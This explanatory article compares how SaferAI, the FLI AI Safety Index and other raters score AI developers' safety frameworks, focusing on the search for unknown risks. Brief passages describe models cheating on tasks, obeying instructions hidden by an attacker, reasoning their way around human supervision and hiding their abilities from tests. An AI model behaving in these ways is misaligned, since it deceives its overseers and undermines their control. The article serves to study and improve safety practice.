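# How external AI developer ratings score handling of unknown risks and safeguard failure

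## Who rates AI developers' safety practices, and how are the ratings built?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are among the best known. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework, and four more did so later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

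Companies at first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and the opening sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes the word "voluntary". Legislators have since begun to rely on these frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, while companies that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must give theirs to the EU AI Office. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that New York's RAISE Act also draws on frameworks. Companies decide what their frameworks contain, and a fine for violating one has an effect only if it includes commitments specific enough to violate.

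That is one reason why outsiders grade the documents. Stelling and colleagues, who wrote their paper at SaferAI, a French risk management nonprofit, also hope to change what companies do. Once one company publishes detailed thresholds, for instance, its rivals have a harder time calling them impractical. Research they cite suggests that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Better frameworks do not necessarily make models safer, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that AI risk management works in the real world.

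SaferAI's rating and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also grades much else, cover frameworks in the most depth.

### The terms

Most frameworks contain an if-then rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, the company must have protections in place that meet a safeguard threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, set a capability threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. SaferAI uses the term Key Risk Indicator (KRI) for a measurable proxy for the level of risk, and Key Control Indicator (KCI) for a measurable proxy for how well the protections work. If the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must reach the matching one.

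All of this depends on tests, which can understate what a model can do. If testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full abilities, a dangerous model can look harmless. To allow for such errors, a company can set a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the point where it acts and the point where it thinks danger begins. For example, a company that believes a model becomes dangerous once it can solve 60% of a set of laboratory problems might tighten its safeguards at 40%, rather than wait for 60% and rely on the test being accurate.

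Thresholds also cover only the dangers a developer has already identified, and most frameworks track two to four areas. An unknown risk is a kind of harm, or a route to harm, that the developer has not yet identified. The usual way to look for unknown risks is open-ended red teaming, which is adversarial testing intended to discover new risks. Testers explore what else the model could do that would be worrying, rather than checking for a known danger, such as whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent.

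A contingency plan is what a company says it will do if a safeguard is missing or fails, or if a model's abilities outgrow the safeguard. Its strongest form is a pause commitment, a promise to stop development or deployment when the required safeguards are not in place. According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The strength of a contingency plan depends on its wording. Discretionary language, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", leaves the company free not to act.

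### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI first graded companies out of 5, with a mark above 4 meaning strong risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which introduced the system, reported that all companies were still far from that mark. By July 2025 SaferAI had moved to 65 criteria on a percentage scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The fullest account of the method is the paper by Stelling and colleagues, whose third version dates from March 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the paper's scores are a few months out of date.

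The paper covers twelve companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Its 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues published in 2025, which combines practice from aviation, nuclear power and banking with what AI companies already do. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

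- **Risk identification** covers the classification of known risks, the search for unknown ones, and risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a risk could turn into harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept and the capability and safeguard thresholds that follow from it.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves, the checks on whether they work, and monitoring after release.
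- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who audits, and what the company tells the public.

Each criterion has a checklist. To score well on qualitative risk tolerance, a framework has to state the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, for example as economic damage for cyberattacks or as a number of deaths for biological weapons.

A scorer then picks one of seven values. A criterion that the framework never mentions gets 0%, bare acknowledgement gets 10%, and sparse, partial treatment gets 25%. A structured approach with important gaps gets 50%, and substantial detail with minor gaps gets 75%. Comprehensive treatment gets 90%, and the highest possible standard gets 100%. The steps are narrower at the two ends because, as Stelling and colleagues argue, distinguishing no treatment from minimal treatment takes more precision than distinguishing between levels in the middle. Discretionary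 language scores lower than a firm promise.

SaferAI weights each criterion by its own judgment of importance, then takes weighted averages at each level up to the total score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) is a sheet that reproduces SaferAI's scores from July 2025. In those scores, risk governance made up 25% of the total, and a group of four equally weighted criteria on decision-making made up 25% of risk governance. Anthropic scored 25% for naming an owner for every key risk, 0% for a management risk committee, 75% for its rules on go/no-go decisions and 75% for its procedures for escalating incidents. Its average for the group was 43.75%, which the sheet rounds to 44%.

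With those weights, a single decision-making criterion makes up about 1.6% of the overall score. A company that rewrote its go/no-go rules and raised its score on them from 75% to 100% would gain roughly 0.4 of a percentage point overall. A company's total therefore doesn't show how it scored on any one practice, and anyone interested in margins or contingency plans has to look at the individual criteria.

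The one exception to plain averaging is that SaferAI sometimes uses the highest score when a company can reach the same goal in different ways. For example, a company with weak internal evaluations can still earn full marks if it brings in outsiders who do robust ones.

Four researchers did the scoring. One first scored three of the dimensions and another scored risk governance, then the other two checked all the scores for consistency between companies. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so readers can dispute any single judgment. The paper acknowledges that reasonable evaluators would sometimes disagree about whether a score should be, say, 25% or 50%. It also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third of the twelve.

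Scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational. Stelling and colleagues measure a young field against industries with decades of accidents behind them, arguing that regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies. A critic could fairly reply that this makes low scores inevitable. Stelling and colleagues answer with the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best-scoring practice of any rated company on every criterion. The ceiling is 51%, almost three times the median. That is good evidence that most companies could write better frameworks today, but weaker evidence that any one of them could reach 51%, since no company has yet adopted all of those practices together.

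### The FLI AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its first Index in November 2024. The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai.

FLI chose these nine companies by their models' rankings on a public leaderboard, their continued investment and their region, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. SaferAI instead rated the companies that kept their Seoul promise to publish a framework. Only five companies appear on both lists. Mistral, a French developer, made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework, so SaferAI's paper does not score it, while FLI's reviewers gave it an F for safety frameworks and the lowest overall score of the nine.

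The Index has 37 indicators in six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). The four under Safety Frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions, because FLI borrowed that structure. Other domains cover subjects well outside frameworks, including benchmark results, whistleblowing and military contracts. A few indicators reflect FLI's own priorities. Under Information Sharing, companies get credit for two things that a company with sound safety practices could decline to do: answering FLI's survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

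FLI's staff collect the evidence, and seven outside reviewers grade it. The July 2026 reviewers were six academics (Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng) and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. FLI assigns reviewers to domains by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain. FLI does not set weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may base a Safety Frameworks grade mostly on thresholds and another mostly on governance.

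The Future of Life Institute (FLI) converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers. An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7, a B+ as 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. (The scale on FLI's web page for the same edition leaves out the pluses and minuses.) FLI averages the reviewers' grades to get a company's grade in each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the overall one. Because the six domains count equally, the ten indicators in Information Sharing together weigh as much as the four in Safety Frameworks.

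In July 2026, overall scores ranged from 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic to 0.33 for Mistral. Letter grades can exaggerate small changes in score. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) and 2.28 in the next edition. Its grade fell from C+ to C because the cutoff for a C+ is 2.3.

SaferAI gives a separate score for a company's search for unknown risks. The FLI Index covers this search under Risk Identification, one of four indicators that each reviewer weighs privately to reach a single letter grade. FLI publishes its evidence sheets and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C came from seven reviewers who agreed or from a split panel. An advantage of FLI's looser method is that an experienced reviewer can mark down a company for something that no checklist anticipated.

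### Other raters, and bodies that do not grade

Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch by himself. According to the site, his scorecard lists actions that companies can take to improve safety, groups them into categories, and weights both by importance. The archived July 2025 copy (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives percentages for seven companies. He announced the current design in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. In a discussion of it, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than any substitute. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

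In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley published an assessment of risk management at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to a brief mention in eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), it compared the four companies with high-priority practices for general-purpose AI and found varying levels of alignment. eWEEK reports no scores from the assessment. The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford research centre, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The index measures how much developers disclose (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), so a company can score well while disclosing poor practices.

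| Rater | Newest edition | Companies | Unit scored | Scale | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Ratings updated July 2026; paper of March 2026 | 12 (in the paper) | 65 weighted criteria | 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% | SaferAI's own researchers |
| FLI AI Safety Index | July 2026 | 9 | Six domains, with 37 indicators as evidence | A+ (4.3) to F (0) | Seven outside reviewers |
| AI Lab Watch | September 2025, no longer maintained | 7 | Weighted criteria in categories | Percentages | Zach Stein-Perlman |
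| UC Berkeley assessment | April 2026 | 4 | High-priority practices | None in eWEEK's account | UC Berkeley |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | 13 | 100 transparency indicators | Score over the 100 indicators | Stanford CRFM |

Percentages from different ratings are not comparable. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, an earlier rapid review of what companies said about safety, gave Amazon 58%, while SaferAI's paper gives it 18%.

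In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung propose seven criteria with six quality tiers, from A to F, but do not grade any company. They acknowledge that graders may struggle to tell the tiers apart, and that the criteria count equally although they are unlikely to be equally important. SaferAI's weights address the second problem but make the total depend on SaferAI's view of what matters.

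Some organisations study the same frameworks without grading them, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. METR lists nine elements that frameworks tend to share and records which companies include each one. Conditions for halting development, for instance, appear in eight of the twelve frameworks. Because METR records only whether an element is present, it counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, even though the passage it quotes describes thresholds that xAI "may utilize". Under SaferAI's rules, that "may" lowers the score.

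The Frontier Hazard Tracker, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, tests models on 17 benchmarks, which cover behavior such as cheating at tasks and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports large differences between models. The tracker does not grade developers' plans or governance.

Auditors would examine developers more closely than any of these bodies do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's practices and safety claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. SaferAI and FLI grade developers without that access.

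## What counts as evidence in each rating?

Without access to a developer's internal records, a rater has to decide which public material to rely on. SaferAI reads only each company's safety framework. FLI reads almost everything it can find about a company and then sends the company a survey.

### Why SaferAI reads only the framework

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, including research papers and system cards. (A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its abilities and safety test results.) By July 2025, when Semafor covered the ratings, SaferAI was scoring only frameworks.

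Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework commits a company to keep doing something, while a model card or research paper may only record what the company did on one occasion. Companies also differ widely in how much they publish, so counting everything could unfairly favor the larger ones. Finally, model cards vary in depth even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

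Stelling and colleagues give the example of open-ended red teaming, which Anthropic described in a 2022 research paper. That paper is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers knew how to search for new dangers and had done so at least once, but weak evidence of what the company was doing in 2025, since the work may have been an experiment that Anthropic later dropped. Stelling and colleagues think it is unclear whether a scorer should credit a practice that the company's current framework leaves out. Scoring only the frameworks means Anthropic gets no credit for the 2022 work. No company in their paper, including Anthropic, scored above 10% for its search for unknown risks.

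This seems reasonable, because a company that still did the work could add a sentence or two about it to its framework. But a cautious lawyer might advise a company to leave out a practice it does follow. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, and California can now fine a developer for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues reply that frameworks are supposed to create this kind of exposure, and that they chose criteria for practices that companies ought to document publicly. In their view, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

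SaferAI scored only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive than the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025. It used version 2.2, from May 2025, because version 3 came out after the assessment closed. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 after nine months, so formal commitments can also be temporary. When companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, the researchers rescored the affected criteria and rechecked other companies' scores.

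SaferAI doesn't score companies without a framework, so they avoid a low score. Cohere ranks last in the table, while the six companies that had not published the framework they promised at the Seoul summit, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), don't appear in it.

### How wording changes a score

SaferAI's scale has no fixed deduction for words like "may", so the scorer has to judge how much a company that uses them is committing to. For example, two companies might describe the same outside test of their models in the same detail, but one writes that it "will" commission the test before each release and the other that it "may" do so where appropriate. Stelling and colleagues say that Google DeepMind's framework relies more heavily than Meta's on conditional phrasing, and quote "may be updated if deemed necessary" as an example.

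Raters penalize discretionary language because a framework is meant to set out a company's plans before a danger appears, while staff, regulators and the public still have time to object. A company that writes "may" tells them little about what it will do and makes a commitment that is almost impossible to break.

The case for flexibility is that nobody knows exactly what future models will be able to do, or which tests will still be useful in two years. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may make discretion pragmatic. A company that writes "may" because it is honestly unsure could be more trustworthy than one that writes "will" and deletes the sentence a year later. SaferAI rates both on what they have written, so the second company scores higher until it changes its framework.

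Independent audits of what a company does give the public some assurance even when the company hasn't made firm written commitments, and SaferAI gives credit for such audits on some criteria. On evaluations, for example, strong outside testing can make up for weak internal testing.

The outside work still has to appear in the framework. A company that mentions its external testers only in system cards would get no credit for them, even if the testers had published their results.

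### What FLI collects

For the July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3. Its staff used system cards, research papers, official policies, company blog posts, and executives' interviews and testimony to governments. They also used news reports, results on outside benchmarks and assessments by other research organisations. They preferred companies' own documents to second-hand accounts, but relied on investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed.

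The most important evidence varies by domain. In Risk Assessment, FLI wants reviewers to grade the tests companies have run on their current flagship models, regardless of what they have promised. Current Harms covers outcomes, such as how models perform on safety benchmarks run by Stanford and the Center for AI Safety, and how companies have responded to serious incidents. In Safety Frameworks, the main evidence is published commitments.

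The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a sheet from the previous edition, gives an idea of the detail that reviewers receive. It has a column for each company's flagship model. The column for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 records that the final rounds of safety tests used the same version of the model that the company released, and that Anthropic tested for biological risks but not chemical ones. One group of tests used long virology tasks, which Anthropic had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, to measure whether the model could help people with little expertise carry out key steps in creating a biological threat. None of this would affect a SaferAI score, since it describes tests that Anthropic ran rather than tests that its framework requires.

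SaferAI gave FLI the material behind its framework assessments, and FLI's staff drew on it to prepare the Safety Frameworks sheets. FLI's reviewers then made their own judgments when grading the companies, based on more than the frameworks.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, yet both got a D- in this domain. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer called "generic". xAI has published and updated a framework, but got a D. A third of a grade seems a small difference when the domain is supposed to assess these frameworks, although reviewers thought xAI's lacked any provisions on governance.

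### The FLI survey

FLI emailed the companies a survey on April 20, 2026, about things they rarely disclose. FLI says the survey has 35 questions, but the report's contents page lists 34. Sixteen of those are about whistleblowing policies, six about external testing before release, three about the use of models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered FLI's survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and it was the first time since the first edition that xAI had not responded. Max Tegmark, who as FLI's chair has a stake in believing the survey is influential, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest at first but that the survey now affects their internal discussions (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

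The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places in the Index. Answering may not have raised their grades, since companies with more safety work to describe are probably more willing to describe it. But it can help a company, because it gives reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have and is itself an indicator under Information Sharing. If every reviewer gave that domain's ten indicators equal weight, moving from an F to an A on this one would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score, which is more than the 0.01 by which Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba Cloud.

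Mistral objects to the whole approach, telling Axios that the Index penalizes open models like its own because the businesses that use them decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and can add their own safety controls. The objection is fair with respect to evidence, since neither rater examines what customers do after downloading a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists determining who is best placed to reduce each risk among the main challenges for policymakers.

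But Mistral could have made this case in the survey. Tegmark said in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that FLI had contacted the company "many, many times". A company that releases open models can also publish a framework. NVIDIA has done both, and SaferAI has scored its framework.

#### Who pays the testers?

Questions 17 and 18 of the 2026 survey cover each outside evaluator's relationship with the company, which system cards often leave out. This includes financial ties, governance ties and whether the evaluator depends on the company for a large part of its business. An evaluator that relies on a developer for income may hesitate to publish bad news about the developer's models. The Future of Life Institute wanted to record all external testing while judging the independence of that testing separately.

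Reviewers concluded that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their testers. Other companies disclosed little about whether their testers had independent governance or were free to publish their findings. Payment makes a tester's freedom to publish more important, though it doesn't prove bias on its own, since someone has to cover the cost of testing.

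SaferAI can't make this distinction. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company could score well for promising a third-party audit and then choose an auditor without enough expertise or independence. FLI's questions would help expose that if the company answered honestly.

Disclosure can also make a company look worse. OpenAI was the only company to tell FLI or the public how its external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that the testing finished only after the model was already in broad use inside the company. FLI now recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use. Its competitors may have done the same or worse, but they disclosed nothing specific for reviewers to criticize.

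### Laws as background

FLI also gives its reviewers a summary of the rules companies face. For each domain, its staff select the most relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice and three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits. The summary shows reviewers what companies already have to do or have volunteered to do. FLI calls it context and doesn't tie any grade to it, so a company that complies with every provision could still get a failing grade.

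A separate summary covers China, where companies publish fewer voluntary commitments, perhaps partly because regulators expect different things of them. For example, a Chinese national standard on the security of generative AI services is officially only a recommendation, but companies follow it because regulators refer to it when deciding whether a service meets its legal duties. A reviewer who didn't know this might think that a company following the standard was doing nothing. However, according to the Risk Assessment sheet, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks.

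Since FLI doesn't tell reviewers how to use this information, one might give Z.ai credit for operating under strict regulation, while another might ask what Z.ai does beyond what the law requires. FLI's recommendations suggest that both views influenced the results. In them, FLI attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to the Chinese regulatory environment, but also describes leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

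SaferAI does not measure legal compliance either. Stelling and colleagues note that some of their criteria resemble provisions in the Code of Practice and suggest that future work could match the criteria to those provisions.

### What other raters count

AI Lab Watch's evidence was closer to FLI's than to SaferAI's. Its scorecard went well beyond frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues group it with the ratings that also consider model cards and companies' safety research. FLI still uses Stein-Perlman's list of that research as evidence for its Existential Safety domain, but its staff had to add papers published after he stopped updating the list and work from companies he had not covered.

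Less information is available about the UC Berkeley assessment. eWEEK reports that the researchers called for stronger documentation and stronger controls in areas such as risk assessment and the management of models after release. This suggests that they looked at what companies had documented, but eWEEK does not explain which sources counted as evidence or how the researchers treated undocumented practices.

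Gray Swan avoids the problem by testing models itself. On its Frontier Hazard Tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on tasks 0.8% of the time and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to iAfrica. Neither rater could find such a difference by reading a framework. But Gray Swan has its own ties to a company it tests. It is developing new benchmarks with Nvidia, though it says that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

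### Where the evidence falls short

SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process but cannot tell whether the process is any good. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that would score well for defining clear capability thresholds, even though it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

The wording of the scale can obscure this limit. For example, a company's "implementation" must appear thorough, with only minor gaps, to earn it 75%. The scorers never see the implementation, so they judge how thoroughly the company has described it. Stelling and colleagues recognize that companies may also make strong promises mainly to improve their reputations. Rating those promises gives companies another reason to make them.

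The Future of Life Institute (FLI) can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume their official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company has poor practices or simply doesn't disclose good ones, and its Index omits some important practices for this reason. For example, companies rarely reveal how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so FLI looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create. FLI also warns that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

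FLI's Current Harms domain depends less on companies' own accounts, but benchmarks and reported incidents miss many harms. FLI expects the domain to understate harms that are difficult to measure or to attribute to a particular company, such as self-harm linked to chatbots. FLI treats benchmark results as a minimum standard.

The reviewers' views matter too, because FLI lets them decide which evidence is most important. FLI chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and acknowledges that their backgrounds shape their judgments. Axios points out that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. Reviewers with different views might read the same vague commitment more generously. SaferAI's staff also have views, but SaferAI publishes quotations and reasoning for every score,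 so readers can check their judgments.

### One company under both systems

Corvane, a hypothetical developer, tests its models carefully but writes very little down. Its staff spend two weeks searching each new model for unlisted dangers. An outside laboratory with no financial ties to Corvane also tests each model, and last year the company delayed a launch because of what the laboratory found. Corvane's four-page framework includes a statement that the company "may conduct further testing as appropriate" and one vague sentence on capability thresholds, but nothing on outside reviewers.

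Suppose instead that Corvane has a thirty-page framework that promises regular open-ended red teaming, annual outside audits and numerical capability thresholds. But nobody works on the red team, the auditor gets most of its income from Corvane, and the thresholds are so high that no model is likely to reach them.

The table shows plausible scores for both versions of Corvane. The SaferAI score is the average of three equally weighted criteria: the search for unknown risks, outside audits and capability thresholds. The careful version gets 10%, 0% and 10%, while the careless version gets 75% on each. For FLI, the table uses two of the six domains and assumes that the careful version describes its tests in system cards and survey answers, while the careless version has no tests to describe.

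| Version of Corvane | SaferAI | FLI Risk Assessment | FLI Safety Frameworks | Average of the two FLI domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good practice, thin framework | 7% | B (3.0) | D (1.0) | 2.0 (C) |
| Poor practice, detailed framework | 75% | D (1.0) | B+ (3.3) | 2.15 (C) |

SaferAI ranks the careless company far ahead of the other. FLI gives both companies a C, so readers have to look at the separate domains to see that they have opposite problems.

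Even this result depends on what Corvane chooses to reveal. If the careful company published no system cards and ignored the survey, FLI's reviewers would have almost nothing to grade. Its Risk Assessment grade could drop to an F, which would cut its average to 0.5. If the careless company claimed in the survey that its red team was active, FLI would have to accept the claim unless a journalist or whistleblower had contradicted it. A B for Risk Assessment would raise its average to 3.15. SaferAI's scores would stay the same in both cases because the frameworks would not have changed. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company with strong practices and sparse documents from one that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them.

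## Do the ratings check whether companies search for risks nobody has listed?

A developer that tests a model only for the dangers on its list can release it with a danger that none of the tests could have caught. Stelling and colleagues argue that this matters more for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, where engineers improved safety gradually by learning from accidents. Some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, which would leave little chance to learn from the first one. Developers are also trying to build systems with new abilities, so the risks may differ from the ones they planned for.

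SaferAI scores whether a company looks for unknown risks before it releases a model, whether it keeps looking afterwards, and whether it explains why it left known risks off its list. Most companies score poorly on all three, and their scores for the search before release are close to zero.

### What SaferAI wants to see before release

SaferAI's criterion 1.2 covers the search for unlisted risks before release, including new routes to a harm that the company already tracks. SaferAI gives the example of a model that can take in much more text at once than earlier ones. Such a model may manage a task it never practised in training, because a user can give it all the relevant material. A company that had judged an older model harmless because the model lacked some piece of knowledge would have to reconsider that judgment.

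SaferAI bases 70% of the score on the company's own search and 30% on a search by outsiders, using nearly the same checklist for both. The company must commit to a dedicated pre-release process for finding unknown risks. It must state what time, resources and model access the searchers get, and justify why these are adequate. It must also describe the expertise the work requires and explain why the searchers have it.

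A developer could fit a plan to search for unlisted risks on one page. For example, it might promise that six people will spend four weeks exploring each new frontier model without a list of target dangers. They would have a version of the model without safety training, which refuses fewer requests, and the same tools that customers can connect to it. The group would have to include a biologist, a security researcher and someone who has studied how models deceive testers. An outside laboratory would do the same work separately.

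To get a top score, the developer would also have to justify those numbers. It could report how many new findings the previous team made in its fourth week, since a team still finding new things in its last few days probably needed longer.

Under criterion 1.3.2.2, SaferAI also expects companies to update their risk models, which describe how harm could happen, in response to discoveries. SaferAI gives the example of a red team finding evidence of instrumental reasoning, meaning that an AI model works out intermediate steps toward a goal, possibly including ways around human supervision. The company would probably have to revise several risk models at once, because an AI model that can evade supervision may also be able to hide its abilities from other tests. NVIDIA scored 10% on this criterion and the other eleven companies scored 0%.

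SaferAI doesn't let outside searchers make up for a company that does no searching itself, although it allows this kind of substitution for evaluations. G42 got 10% for its internal search and 0% for outside search, which came to 7% on the whole criterion because internal search counts for 70% of the score. A company that hired an excellent outside laboratory but had no team of its own could therefore get at most 30%, compared with 70% for a company with an excellent team and no outsiders.

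This split is debatable. A company's own staff know the model best and can start earlier, but their employer loses money if they find something that delays the release. Outsiders who don't depend on the company for income have less to lose.

### The scores

The table lists SaferAI's scores for the twelve companies, from highest to lowest overall score. The scores come from the March 2026 paper, so they don't include SaferAI's July 2026 update.

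| Company | Explains which risks it leaves out (1.1.2) | Searches for unknown risks before release (1.2) | Looks for new risks after release (3.2.4.1) | Acts on new risks found after release (3.2.4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
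| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Anthropic came first overall but scored 0% for looking for unknown risks, both before and after release.

Amazon got the highest score on criterion 1.2 for showing what Stelling and colleagues call minimal awareness that expert red teamers can uncover new ways for harm to happen. G42 also signalled that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said that it may test for "emerging risks". All three got credit only for recognizing the problem, and none stated an intention to discover kinds of risk that it had not already identified.

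G42 made almost no commitment to look for unknown risks, even though SaferAI helped write its framework. This suggests that companies are reluctant to make such a commitment.

Stelling and colleagues give two different counts of the companies that scored zero. In their discussion, they write that eight of the twelve scored 0% and the rest 10%, but their full table of scores has nine at 0%, two at 7% and one at 10%. The table is probably right, since it matches the three companies they name elsewhere as having received credit.

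#### How OpenAI once got 3%

In SaferAI's July 2025 scores, OpenAI was the only one of five companies to get anything for this search. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all got 0%. SaferAI then divided the criterion into five smaller items, and a sheet from the Future of Life Institute lists their weights:

| Part | Item | Weight within the part | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search (70%) | Method, including resources, time and access to the model | 70% | 0% |
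| Internal search (70%) | Expertise | 30% | 10% |
| Outside search (30%) | Expertise | 33% | 0% |
| Outside search (30%) | Resources, time and access to the model | 33% | 10% |
| Outside search (30%) | Promise not to interfere with the findings | 34% | 0% |

OpenAI's score for internal search was 30% of 10%, or 3%. Its score for outside search was 33% of 10%, or 3.3%. The two parts then combine as follows:

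0.70 × 3% + 0.30 × 3.3% = 2.1% + 0.99% = 3.09%

The sheet rounds this to 3%. OpenAI got it for two brief acknowledgements, without any credit for having a method.

OpenAI's score had dropped to 0% by March 2026, but probably not because its framework got worse. OpenAI published the second version of the framework in April 2025, and Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated theirs during the study. SaferAI replaced the five items with two, and it may also have become stricter about very brief mentions. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta 10% each for using red-team findings in their risk models, and in March 2026 it gave all four 0%.

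Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed over time so that readers can track companies' progress. But differences of a few points between these two sets of scores are too small to show progress, because changes in the criteria could explain them.

SaferAI still scores companies on whether they promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings, but now counts this as part of transparency about evaluation results. All twelve companies scored 0% on it. The promise matters especially for unknown risks, because if an outside tester finds a danger that is on nobody's list and the company stops the tester from publishing, other developers won't know to look for it.

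### What OpenAI removed from its framework

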